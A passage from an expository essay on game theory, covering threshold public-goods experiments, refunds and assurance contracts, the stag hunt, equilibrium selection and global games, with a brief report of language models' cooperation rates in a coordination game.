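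Her own deliberation is evidence too. If she was strongly drawn to red and was persuaded to choose blue only by working through an argument about blocs, she has learned that people like her start out drawn to red and that most of them will never come across the argument. She should lower her estimate of the blue share before she presses a button. Under the flat belief, lowering the whole range by 15 points, to between 10% and 60%, leaves the benefit of a blue vote at one life but raises the risk from 50% to 80%. If she lowers it by more than 25 points, the whole range falls below 50%, and a blue press by her and a small bloc could only add to the deaths.

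## Paying for a shared good in the laboratory

Over about ten years the psychologist Robyn Dawes, the political scientist John Orbell and their colleagues gave more than 1,000 people in Oregon, Utah and Arizona a choice related to the buttons, but with real money. Each person could keep a few dollars or give them up, and the whole group got a bonus if enough people gave.

These games test the premise that one option is never worse than the others. Keeping the money is the better choice in most cases, but in one case it is worse, even for someone who cares only about her own earnings.

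### The seven-person game

In the standard version of the game in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986), seven strangers each receive a promissory note for $5. Each chooses once, in secret, to keep the note or give it to the group. The threshold is three givers in some groups and five in others. If the group reaches the threshold, all seven get a $10 bonus, including those who kept their $5. If it doesn't, nobody gets a bonus and the givers lose their money.

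Caporael, Dawes and colleagues explain in *Selfishness examined* (1989) that the researchers tried to remove every outside reason for giving. Players could not talk, and they collected their earnings one at a time, so nobody could share, reward or punish afterwards. The experimenter spoke of "giving" and "keeping" and avoided the word "contribute". Before choosing, everyone took a short quiz on the payoffs.

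With a threshold of five, a player's earnings depend on how many of the other six give:

| Others who give | 0 to 3 | Exactly 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| She keeps | $5 | $5 | $15 |

If exactly four others give, she is pivotal, and giving earns her $5 more than keeping. In the other two columns, giving earns her $5 less. So keeping is not even weakly dominant.

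This is easy to miss because Caporael and colleagues print the payoffs in a table with only two columns, one for fewer than five contributions and one for five or more. In both columns, a player who keeps her money is $5 ahead of one who gives. But the totals include the player's own contribution, so when exactly four others give, her choice decides which column she ends up in. Comparing payoffs within each column ignores this, and the student made the same mistake when she sorted her prospects into passing and failing and decided not to study. The players also saw payoffs arranged by the total number of givers, which may have made keeping look better than it was.

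Let p be the probability that she is pivotal. Giving gains her 5p − 5(1 − p), or 10p − 5 dollars on average, so she benefits only if p is above one half. If each of the others gives independently with the same probability, the chance that exactly four of them give is at most 33%, which it reaches when that probability is two-thirds. The maximum is the same when the threshold is three. A self-interested player who thinks of the others in this way will always keep her money.

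But she might instead be fairly sure that four particular people will give and the other two won't. In *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, Rapoport (1985) derived the choice with the highest expected payoff in this game under three assumptions about what players expect of one another.

The game has two kinds of equilibrium, one in which nobody gives and one in which exactly five people do. With five givers the group earns $80 in total, the most it can. It earns $70 if all seven give and $35 if nobody does. The best result for the group is therefore an equilibrium, but there are 21 ways to choose the five givers, and everyone would rather be one of the two keepers.

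### Refunds and forced payment

A player might keep her money for two reasons. She may fear that too few others will give and that her $5 will be wasted. Or she may hope that enough others will give without her, so that she gets the bonus and keeps the $5 as well. Dawes and colleagues call these motives *fear* and *greed*, and they changed the rules to remove one motive at a time.

In the refund version, which they call a money-back guarantee, givers get their $5 back if the group misses the threshold. In the forced-payment version, everyone pays if the group reaches it, so keepers end up with $10 instead of $15. The next table shows how much a player gains by giving instead of keeping:

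| Others who give (threshold of five) | 0 to 3 | Exactly 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Refund | $0 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Forced payment | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |

Neither keeping nor giving is dominant in any version. With a refund, giving has the higher expected payoff if the player is more likely to be pivotal than unnecessary. With forced payment, it does if she is more likely to be pivotal than to waste her money. Under either rule, giving can be the better choice even if she is pivotal less than half of the time.

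Optimism about the others is a reason not to give under the refund rule and a reason to give under forced payment. Suppose again that each of the others gives independently with the same probability. With a refund and a threshold of five, giving has the higher expected payoff only if that probability is below about 66%. Above that, the others are too likely to reach the threshold without her. With forced payment, giving has the higher expected payoff only if the probability is above about 66%, because below that the risk that too few will join her is too great. With a threshold of three, the cutoff is about 34% under both rules.

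Dawes and colleagues expected forced payment to work better than a refund. If players come to believe that a refund will persuade the others to give, each has more reason to keep her own money, so the belief undermines itself. Under forced payment, the same belief gives each player more reason to contribute, and Dawes and colleagues therefore call that rule "stable".

### How many people gave

The researchers ran the comparison three times. The last time, 35 people played each version with a threshold of five, and they gave much less often than the earlier players had:

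| Share who gave | Earlier runs, threshold of three | Earlier runs, threshold of five | Last run, threshold of five | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51% | 64% | 26% | 51% |
| Refund | 61% | 65% | 43% | 58% |
| Forced payment | 86% | 93% | 77% | 87% |

Overall, the refund did not raise giving significantly above the standard game, while forced payment did. Caporael and colleagues conclude that people who keep their money do so mainly out of greed rather than fear.

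The three versions rank in the same order in every column, but the level of giving is much less consistent. In the standard game with a threshold of five, the rate of giving was 64% in one set of groups and 26% in another. A single experiment, even one with real money, may therefore predict poorly how many strangers will take a risk for a shared benefit.

Self-interest doesn't explain the levels of giving either. In the refund version with a threshold of five, 65% of the earlier players gave, almost exactly the rate at which a self-interested player would be indifferent between giving and not giving. But with a threshold of three, 61% gave, although the rate of indifference is 34%. A player in those groups who correctly expected 61% of the others to give would have earned about $3.50 more on average by not giving.

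When the group needed more givers, players gave more often and expected the others to give more, as if they assumed that the group would get the givers it needed.

### Whether greed explains it

In the last run, the researchers also asked players to estimate the chance that too few others would give, that exactly four would, and that five or more would. Since the gain from giving is a simple weighted average, we can work out what each version offered the players by their own estimates:

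| | Too few others | Pivotal | Enough without her | Average gain from giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 21% | 32% | −$2.90 |
| Refund | 27% | 25% | 48% | −$1.15 |
| Forced payment | 27% | 24% | 50% | −$0.15 |

The refund protected players from losing their $5, but it also made them more confident that the group would succeed without them. They put the chance of this at 48%, compared with 32% in the standard game, so they had more to gain by free riding. Dawes and colleagues had predicted this effect. In their summary, they say that the estimates give it some support but that a full explanation also needs the players' motives.

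The three versions rank the same by average gain as by contribution rate, which suggests that players did respond to the money, but the average gain is negative in all three. In the standard game, the nine people who gave thought they had a 29% chance of being pivotal, so by their own estimates they were giving up $2.10 on average. The estimates fit the choices better in the forced-payment version, where giving was worth about 15 cents to those who gave and would have cost those who kept their money $1.30.

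Caporael and colleagues stress that 67% of givers, across all versions, thought the group would succeed without them, and they take this as evidence against self-interest. But 27 of the 51 givers in that run were in the forced-payment version, where an unnecessary contribution costs the giver nothing. The result is a problem for the self-interest explanation only in the other two versions.

People's choices may also partly shape their estimates. There is evidence that people use their own behaviour as a guide to what others will do, much as the evidential reasoner did with the buttons. Someone who has just decided to give may then raise their estimate of what others will give.

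Forced payment also removes a motive other than greed. In the standard game, a giver can end up with $10 while someone who gave nothing ends up with $15. A person who doesn't care about the extra $5 may still refuse to pay while others profit. Under forced payment, everyone ends up with $10 if the group succeeds, so she has no such complaint. We can't tell from the 87% rate whether people stopped being tempted to free ride or stopped worrying that others would.

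### How close this comes to the buttons

For someone who cares only about her own survival, the red and blue buttons resemble the forced-payment version. In both games, the risky choice leaves her much worse off if too few others make it, and both choices give the same result if enough others do. The games differ when her choice is pivotal. A pivotal player in the laboratory raises her earnings from $5 to $10 by giving, while a pivotal player in the button game survives whichever button she presses.

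We could turn one game into the other by guaranteeing $10 to anyone who keeps her money. Keeping would then pay $10 in every column, and giving would pay $0, $10 and $10, so giving would be weakly dominated, as blue is.

So the 87% doesn't show that most people would press blue. In the laboratory, everyone would miss out on a bonus if they all kept their money, so each of them had a selfish reason to want the group to succeed. By contrast, purely selfish people would lose nothing if everyone pressed red. The laboratory result does suggest that people will often take a risk together when free riders can't profit from it, and nobody can free ride on a blue majority either.

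### Talking before choosing

Letting groups talk before choosing was the most effective change to the game, and it cost nothing. In *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (1983), van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes compared groups that could talk with groups that couldn't. The silent groups missed the threshold 35% of the time, and slightly more than half of those that reached it had more contributors than they needed. All twelve groups that talked got the bonus.

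Every group that talked used the time to decide who would give, and everyone they named gave. Ten of the groups named exactly as many people as they needed, usually by drawing lots or asking for volunteers, and one group tried to find out which members needed the money most.

This solution follows from the payoff table. Once the group has named five givers, each of them knows that the group will fail without her. If she trusts the other four to give, she expects to be in the middle column, where giving earns $10 and keeping earns $5. No one can enforce the agreement, but no named giver gains by breaking it alone. Van de Kragt and colleagues call giving in this position reasonable "albeit not a dominant strategy", because it depends on expecting the others to be reasonable too.

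If being pivotal were the whole explanation, people would give just as reliably when an experimenter named the five. Van de Kragt, Orbell, Dawes and others tested this with a threshold of five:

| Setting | Share who gave | Groups that got the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Any five of nine people, no talking | 47% | 6 of 10 |
| Any five of nine people, talking | 84% | 10 of 10 |
| Five of nine people picked by lot, no talking | 84% | 6 of 11 |
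| Five of nine people picked by lot, talking | 100% | 11 of 11 |
| Five people, all needed, no talking | 64% | 0 of 5 |

In the two rows where people were drawn by lot, only the five people drawn could give, and the shares are shares of those five. In the second row, the players didn't learn how many givers they needed until after they had talked, so they couldn't name the right number in advance.

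The most surprising result is in the last row. Everybody could see that the group needed everyone to give, so nobody could free ride, yet a third of the players kept their money and no group succeeded. Their caution made sense, because giving pays in this game only if the chance that all four others give is above one half. For that, each of them must be about 84% likely to give. If each is 64% likely, the chance that all four give is only 17%. This game has the same structure as the stag hunt, in which people can fail to cooperate without anyone being greedy.

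Talking also increased giving when keeping was strictly dominant. The researchers again picked five of nine people by lot, but now each of the five would get the bonus only if the other four gave, whatever she did. Keeping therefore always earned her $5 more than giving. After talking, 24 of 25 people gave, compared with 28% without talking.

A defender of dominance reasoning can reply that the players cared about more than the $5. If the other four gave, a player's contribution brought each of them $10, so she could give up $5 to get $40 for people she had just been talking to. She may also have promised to give. Including either consideration in the payoffs can make giving the better choice. But then no one could have told from the dollar amounts alone which option was dominant, and the talking changed what the players wanted without changing those amounts.

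Caporael and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion appeals to people's consciences, which should make them more generous to everybody. They describe an experiment in which 14 people split into two rooms of seven. Each could keep $6 or give it up so that six other people got $2 each. Without discussion, 38% gave when the money went to people in their own room and 20% when it went to the other room. After discussion, the figures were 79% and 29%. Discussion therefore made people much more generous to their own group but only slightly more generous to the other. The researchers attribute this to *ingroup bias*, a tendency to favour one's own group, even one that an experimenter has just created at random.

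Promises may explain part of the result, since people could make promises to others in their own room but not to the people next door. Some groups learned only after talking that their money would go to the other room, and 59% of their members still gave, compared with 30% in groups that had no chance to talk. They had made no promises to these strangers and shared no identity with them. Perhaps they had already made up their minds and saw no reason to reconsider in the three minutes they had left.

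Talking before the choice doesn't always help. The economist Thomas Palfrey and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal found that messages had no discernible effect in a threshold game in which each player's cost of giving was known only to that player. Players have more trouble agreeing on who should pay when anyone can claim that giving would cost them too much.

Paying for a shared good is also harder in a large group. Van de Kragt and colleagues accept that the problem of unreasonable members grows with size, though they think groups can adapt. *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups whose members have private costs, and looks for the best arrangement under which members are willing to report those costs honestly and follow instructions. In very large groups, an organisation based on volunteers comes close to the best, but its chance of success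 approaches either one or zero, depending on how quickly the required share of members falls as the group grows.

### Larger rewards and outside money

Contributions in threshold games also depend on how much the group stands to gain. Economists measure this by the *step return*, the total value of the shared good divided by the total contribution needed to get it. In the seven-person game with a threshold of five, it is $70 divided by $25, or 2.8. People give more when the step return is higher, both in pooled results from earlier experiments and in an experiment that compared low, medium and high returns.

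Dawes's own groups don't fit this pattern. With a threshold of three, the step return rises to 4.7, yet a smaller share of players gave. The two results are compatible because lowering the threshold raises the return but also makes it easier to leave the giving to others.

Refunds have worked better in other studies than they did in Dawes's laboratory. David Schmidtz, Mark Isaac and James Walker found that refunds significantly increased contributions in another threshold game. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to contribute to a university's fundraising campaign and varied the terms. Promising to return the money if the campaign fell short increased contributions, and announcing that the university had already raised 67% of the target, instead of 10%, increased them nearly sixfold.

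These donors could choose how much to give, and many had probably never thought of giving. A refund may have shown them that the university was serious. The players in Dawes's game were playing for a bonus and had to choose, so a refund could only change the odds they faced.

### Paying contributors when the project fails

With a refund, someone who is sure that the group will miss the threshold gets $5 whether or not she contributes, so she gains nothing by giving. This arrangement is called an *assurance contract*. On crowdfunding sites, for example, people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a *dominant assurance contract*, which also pays contributors a bonus on top of their refund when the project fails.

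We can see how it works by adding a $1 bonus to the game in which five people must all give:

| | At least one other keeps | All four others give |
|---|---|---|
| She gives | $6 | $10 |
| She keeps | $5 | $5 |

Giving is now strictly dominant. A player doesn't need to trust the others or estimate what they will do, because even if she expects too few of them to give, she gives to collect the bonus. If everyone reasons this way, the group succeeds and nobody has to pay bonuses. An entrepreneur could therefore profit by offering such a contract and charging a little more than the project costs.

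Under the contract, giving is no longer dominant when the group can succeed without everyone. In the seven-person game with a threshold of five and a $1 bonus, a player who gives gains $1 compared with not giving if too few others give and $5 if she is pivotal, but loses $5 if the others succeed without her. If each of the others is equally likely to give, giving has the higher expected payoff up to a probability of about 68%, hardly higher than the 66% for a plain refund.

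The bonus removes the bad equilibrium in which nobody gives, because any one person could then earn $1 by giving alone. Whenever fewer than five people give, anyone keeping their money would do better to give it. The only equilibria without random choices have exactly five givers. If the organiser could also force everyone to pay after a success, giving would be weakly dominant at any threshold, but an organiser with that power would have less need of a contract.

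Requiring everyone to sign also has a drawback, because one person can block a project that the rest want. Suppose one of the five people values the shared good at only $3. If the other four sign, she gets $3 by signing and keeps $5 by refusing, so she may refuse. The organiser can lower the threshold so that the project can go ahead without her, but then people who do want it can hope to free ride. How well the contract works therefore depends on how much the organiser knows about what people want, which the tables here take as given.

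Economists have tested refund bonuses on a laboratory platform modelled on crowdfunding, where people can contribute several times before a deadline. Some campaigns offered no bonus, while others offered a bonus of 20% of each contribution if the campaign failed. In some of the campaigns with bonuses, only contributions from the first half qualified. Bonuses made campaigns more likely to succeed, and limiting them to early contributions worked about as well and cost less. Players seem to use early contributions to judge how many others will free ride, and give more or less accordingly.

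## The stag hunt: the safe choice is not dominant

When a laboratory group could succeed only if all five members gave, nobody could free ride, yet no group succeeded. Games with this structure take their name from an example that Jean-Jacques Rousseau used in 1755. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them help. Any hunter can leave and catch a rabbit alone, but a rabbit is worth less than a share of the stag. In a *stag hunt*, everyone does best if all of them take the risk, but each does better to play safe if anyone else does.

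### Aumann's payoffs

The game theorist Robert Aumann discussed a two-player version in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Bob plays safe | Bob takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays safe | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| Ann takes the risk | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

If Bob plays safe, Ann gets 7 by playing safe and 0 by taking the risk. If Bob takes the risk, she gets 8 by playing safe and 9 by joining him. Neither option is dominant, even weakly, so the third premise of the argument from dominance is false here. It is an equilibrium for both to play safe, and another for both to take the risk.

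Ann's best choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. Let p be the probability that he takes the risk. Taking it herself is worth 9p on average, and playing safe is worth 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, so the risk is better only when p is above 7/8. If she is 80% sure that Bob will take the risk, she should still play safe, since that is worth 7.8 and the risk 7.2. But she had to estimate what Bob will do to reach this answer, which the argument from dominance was supposed to make unnecessary.

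### Safe options and dominant options

People often call an option dominant when it is only safe. Playing safe guarantees Ann at least 7, while taking the risk could leave her with nothing. Playing safe is therefore her *maximin* choice, the option with the best worst case. It isn't dominant, because if Bob takes the risk, Ann gets one point more by taking it too.

The red button is both safe and dominant for someone who cares only about surviving. To see what separates the two games, we can change one number in Aumann's table, the payoff R that each player gets if both take the risk. The risk is then better when p is above 7/(R − 1):

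| Payoff to each if both take the risk | The risk is better if the other takes it with probability above |
|---|---|
| 8 | no probability is high enough |
| 8.1 | 98.6% |
| 9 | 87.5% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 36 | 20% |

In the top row, if Bob takes the risk, Ann gets 8 whichever option she chooses, so playing safe is weakly dominant. A self-interested person choosing a button is in the same position, and no belief about the others makes blue better for her. In every other row, if Bob takes the risk, Ann gets more by taking it too, so the risk is the rational choice when she is confident enough that he will take it.

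### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Neither option is dominant and both equilibria are stable, so the players need another way to choose which equilibrium to aim for. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Under one of them, an equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* over another if every player gets more from it. Here, the equilibrium in which both players take the risk is payoff-dominant, because each gets 9 instead of 7.

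An equilibrium is *risk-dominant* if it is the safer one when each player is unsure of the other. In a two-player game, we find it by calculating what each player would lose by departing from each equilibrium alone, then multiplying the two players' losses. Ann loses 7 if she alone departs from mutual safety, and only 1 if she alone departs from mutual risk. The product is 49 for mutual safety and 1 for mutual risk, so mutual safety, which has the larger product, is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose option does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, playing safe yields 7.5 on average and taking the risk yields 4.5.

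Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority. Ann and Bob both prefer 9 to 7, each knows that the other does, and they have nothing to bargain over. The better equilibrium also stands out, as noon did for the people meeting in New York. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) calls aiming for the best equilibrium "obviously the 'correct' coordinating principle". But he thinks being correct is not enough, because Ann must also think it likely that Bob finds the principle obvious and that he thinks the same of her. In Aumann's game, "likely" means a probability above 87.5%.

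The case for risk dominance is that a player with no idea what the other will do should treat both options as equally likely. But Ann knows that Bob can see the same table and is trying to solve the same problem, and nothing about him in particular supports an even chance. Both criteria therefore add a belief about the other player that the theory of expected payoffs does not specify. Some philosophers reject both and say that Ann should ask what she and Bob ought to do together, a proposal discussed in the case of two people with one button each.

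Harsanyi later changed his position, writing that Aumann's arguments about what happens when the players can talk had convinced him to use risk dominance alone (reported in Charness 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*).

### What a promise is worth

Suppose Bob tells Ann, before they choose, that he will take the risk. If he means it, he wants her to take it too, because he then gets 9 instead of 0. If he plans to play safe, he still wants her to take the risk, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that she learns nothing from it. Even if both agree to take the risk, the agreement gives neither any reason to expect the other to keep it.

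The economist Joseph Farrell replied that it matters when Bob decides. Aumann's argument is compelling if Bob chooses before he speaks, but if he speaks first, the promise may affect his choice. Once he expects Ann to believe him, he does best to keep his word, which gets him 9 instead of 8. Farrell and Matthew Rabin call a message like this *self-committing*. They accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talking would work anyway.

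Bob should play safe only if he thinks the chance that Ann will take the risk is below 7/8, so lying appeals to him only if he doubts that she will believe him. This doesn't refute Aumann, because Ann may suspect that Bob has this doubt, but it shows that the promise can succeed if both players expect promises to succeed.

Russell Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment in which playing safe paid 800 points whatever the other player did, while taking the risk paid 1,000 points if both players did it and nothing if only one did. In the second half of their sessions, both players took the risk in 0% of cases without messages, 53% when one player could announce a plan, and 90% when both could. But a player who planned to play safe had nothing to gain by misleading the other, so Aumann's argument doesn't apply to this game.

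Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton compared that game with one where, unlike in Cooper's game, a player who plays safe gains if the other takes the risk. When both players had announced that they would take the risk, they did so 96% of the time in Cooper's game and only 50% of the time in the second game. Messages still raised the share taking the risk in the second game from 19% to 42%. This supports Aumann's view that the incentive to mislead makes promises less informative, but not his stronger claim that they carry no information.

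Charness got a very different result in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, he paired students at random, and one member of each pair could tick a box on a slip of paper saying which option he or she intended to choose. The stakes in one version were exactly ten times Aumann's, in pesetas, and in two others a lone risk-taker lost less. The results across all versions were:

| Setting | Share of choices that were risky | Pairs in which both took the risk |
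|---|---|---|
| No messages | 35% | 16% |
| Sender writes a message, then chooses | 91% | 86% |
| Sender chooses, then writes a message | 47% | 38% |

When senders wrote first and promised to take the risk, 94% of them kept the promise, and 94% of the people who read it took the risk too. Senders kept their promises more than 7/8 of the time, so readers were right to trust them. When everyone knew that the sender had chosen before writing, results varied greatly between groups and overall did not differ significantly from those without messages. Farrell had already identified the order of writing and choosing as the condition the argument depended on.

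To check whether the students felt bound by what they had written, Charness also had some of them play a prisoner's dilemma. In that game 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised cooperated. A written promise worked in the stag hunt, where keeping it is the best reply to being believed, but failed in the prisoner's dilemma, where breaking it is dominant.

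### How private doubt about the payoffs selects an equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten added risk dominance to game theory as an extra principle. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived it from the elimination of dominated options, by assuming that the players are very slightly unsure of the payoffs. Economists call such models *global games*.

Suppose that playing safe pays x if the other player also plays safe, and x + 1 if the other takes the risk. If x is 7, this is Aumann's game. Neither player knows x exactly. Each gets a private reading of x, with an error equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. Before the readings, they consider all values of x across a wide range about equally likely. If Ann thinks that Bob will take the risk with probability p, her expected gain from playing safe instead of taking the risk is her reading minus 8p.

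1. If Ann's reading is above 8, she plays safe, because that is better even if Bob is certain to take the risk. Bob does the same with a reading above 8.
2. Suppose that Ann's reading is exactly 8. Bob's reading is as likely to be above hers as below it, and if it is above, he plays safe. So the chance that he takes the risk is at most one half, which makes playing safe better for her by at least 4. She must therefore also play safe with readings slightly below 8. The limit is 7.84, where she gives only a 2% chance to Bob's reading being above 8.
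3. Bob can work this out too, so both of them play safe above 7.84. Step 2 now applies with 7.84 in place of 8, which lowers the limit to about 7.7. Each repetition lowers it further, until it reaches 4. At that point an even chance that Bob takes the risk no longer makes playing safe better.
4. The same reasoning works from the other end. With a reading below 0, Ann takes the risk even if Bob is certain to play safe. Repeating the steps raises this limit to 4.

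So each player takes the risk if the reading is below 4 and plays safe if it is above 4. When x is 7, both play safe. The risk-dominant equilibrium also changes when x is 4, because the losses from switching alone are then equal. A player who switches alone loses x if both were playing safe and 8 − x if both were taking the risk.

A possible payoff above 8 affects two people even when both know that x is close to 7. If Ann's reading is 7, Bob's could be 7.2, and if it is, he has to allow for hers being 7.4, and so on up to 8 and beyond. Each knows that neither option is dominant, but this is not common knowledge. The reasoning relies on these chains of beliefs about each other's beliefs, and it works however small the errors in the readings are, as long as they are private and not zero.

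The chain of reasoning depends on the players' information being private as well as uncertain. If somebody announced x to both players, it would break and both equilibria would return. *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games* (Park, Touri and Vasconcelos, 2026) studies a group whose members can join a task at once, or wait to see how many others join and then join for a smaller reward. In a very large group, the share who join early reveals the task's exact difficulty to everyone who waited. For a middle range of difficulty, those who waited are back in an ordinary stag hunt, where all of them joining and none of them joining are both equilibria. Park and colleagues assume that they all join. On that assumption, the option to wait can bring in more people than a single chance to join, provided the reward for joining late is sufficiently smaller.

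Carlsson and van Damme showed that rational players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium when their information about the payoffs is private and slightly imperfect. They did not show that this holds for all rational players. The situation they describe is common, but whether a particular pair of people is in it depends on what they know.

### Many players and a threshold

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended this reasoning to large groups, such as speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. A player whose reading is exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether it is high or low compared with everyone else's, so she should consider any share of others taking the risk, from 0% to 100%, equally likely.

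Suppose that the risky option succeeds if at least a share t of the group takes it. Compared with playing safe, it gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails. Under the flat belief, the chance of success is 1 − t, so the risk is better when G/L is greater than t/(1 − t):

| Share needed | The risk is better if the gain is more than |
|---|---|
| 25% | one third of the loss |
| 50% | the loss |
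| 75% | 3 times the loss |
| 90% | 9 times the loss |

Neither this rule nor the argument from dominance relies on a player's own expectations about other people, but the reasons differ. Under this rule other people's behaviour matters, but the payoffs and the threshold determine what a player should expect them to do. If she follows the rule and plays safe although she is sure that most people will take the risk, she isn't ignoring evidence of a majority, because according to the theory most rational players with information like hers would not take it. Someone who has seen most people take the risk in similar circumstances has evidence that the theory is wrong about these people, and should go by that evidence.

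In a small group, a player at the cutoff should treat every possible number of other risk-takers as equally likely. In the laboratory game where all five players had to give, that means a one-in-five chance that all four others give. Giving is then worth $2 on average and keeping is worth $5, so nobody should give. No group succeeded, as the theory predicts, but 64% of the players gave.

The proof requires that the risky option become more attractive as more people take it, so it doesn't cover the seven-person game with a threshold of five, where a player has no selfish reason to give once five others have. It also doesn't cover the button game for someone who cares about other lives, because her press helps them only when the others split exactly in half. Even so, if she has the same flat belief, that every percentage of blue presses among the others from 0% to 100% is equally likely, pressing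 blue would save half a life on average at a 50% risk to her own. An impartial chooser would be indifferent, and anyone who valued her own life even slightly more than a stranger's would press red.

### Large groups and pairs

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Groups of 14 to 16 students repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. Each round paid a student 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, they each earned $1.30. Choosing 1 guaranteed 70 cents, while choosing 7 earned only 10 cents if anyone else chose 1.

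Suppose a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Then 7 is better than 1 if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50%. In a pair, her partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, if the others choose independently, each of the 14 has to be more than 95% likely to choose it. The payoffs are the same in both cases, but a small doubt about each player matters more in the larger group because all of them have to choose 7.

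Crawford reports that the students' first choices were widely spread and that 72% of them had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort, which made 7, the highest effort, weakly dominant. In the next round 84% chose it, and by the fifth round 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds. Pairs who stayed together, however, settled on the highest effort.

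These students recognised a dominant option when they had one. Without one, the large groups ended up at the safe choice, and everyone earned a little over half of what they could have. The figures show where play settled after each group had repeatedly seen its lowest effort. They are less informative about what a person should do when the group meets only once, and the students disagreed in their first choices.

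### What predicts risky play

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested payoff dominance and risk dominance against data from eight earlier experiments with 970 people, and then against their own data. Payoff dominance predicts that nearly everyone will take the risk in every stag hunt, which they don't. Risk dominance predicts that few people will take the risk where playing safe is risk-dominant, but in the earlier games of that sort, the share taking it by the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

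In the new experiment, students played sixteen stag hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds, with a different partner every round. Two players who took the risk got 90 points each, and two who played safe got 60. The other payoffs varied, and so did the probability that a player needed to assign to her partner's taking the risk before it was worthwhile. Five of the sixteen games show the pattern:

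| Probability needed | Payoff to a lone risk-taker | Took the risk in round 1 | Took the risk in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 40 | 84% | 97% |
| 44% | 40 | 73% | 84% |
| 47% | 20 | 59% | 40% |
| 80% | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 10 | 40% | 9% |

Taking the risk is risk-dominant in the top three rows, where the probability needed is below one half, yet most students ended up playing safe in the third. Across all sixteen games, people took the risk more often when they needed less confidence in their partner, and this relationship strengthened with experience. The cutoff therefore predicts choices better than either criterion, though not completely. In the 80% row, half the students took the risk in the last round, perhaps because they lost only 20 points if it failed.

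Two other findings make a single choice harder to predict. In one game where the risky option was risk-dominant, the share of players choosing it reached more than 90% with experience in one session but fell below 20% in another. Students who played only one of the games also chose the risky option much more often than those who played all sixteen at once. Paying people in lottery tickets, a method meant to make them neutral towards risk, changed little, so a dislike of gambling doesn't explain the safe choices.

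Theories of learning give another reason to expect groups to drift towards safety. Suppose 80 people play Aumann's game with random partners, usually choosing what is best given how the others are playing but occasionally making a mistake. If everyone is playing safe, more than 70 of them have to choose the risky option by mistake at about the same time before it becomes the better choice. Just over 10 mistakes are enough to make playing safe better when everyone is taking the risk. As mistakes become rarer, the group spends almost all its time in the risk-dominant equilibrium, where everyone plays safe.

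Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, prove that the group settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead if the learners like risk enough. In Aumann's game, with their simpler learning rule, the players would have to value a coin toss between 9 and 0 at about 7.6, well above its average of 4.5.

Language models also differ in how they play such games. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had them play a two-player game in which each could keep a small reward or give it up to look up a danger facing the other. In a simplified version of the game, looking it up is the better choice only if the other player is more than 90% likely to do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up 100% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 90%, Muse Spark 1.1 51% and Fable 5 27%. The two lowest rates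 are hard to interpret as caution, because both models gave validly formatted answers less than half the time. In a separate test where the partner was certain to cooperate, Fable 5 looked up the danger in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff.

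## Two people with one button each: asking what the group should do

In the stag hunt, each player looks after her own payoff, so when both play safe it is tempting to blame self-interest. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives an example with the same difficulty but no self-interest. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button that they can push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other, and both want only the best overall result, so each cell of the table needs just one number:

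| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Each has done the best he could given what the other did, because pushing alone would have lowered the result from 6 to 0. But they would have got 10 if both had pushed.

Neither has broken the rule of *act-utilitarianism*, the view that each person should do whichever available act has the best consequences. They would also have followed the rule if they had both pushed. So every member of a group can follow the rule and the group can still miss the best result.

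Most people reply that both should obviously push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational people of goodwill, each knowing what the other is like, will act as if they had agreed to push. Regan accepts that pushing is sensible but points out that the act-utilitarian rule doesn't explain why. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the rule requires Whiff not to push either.

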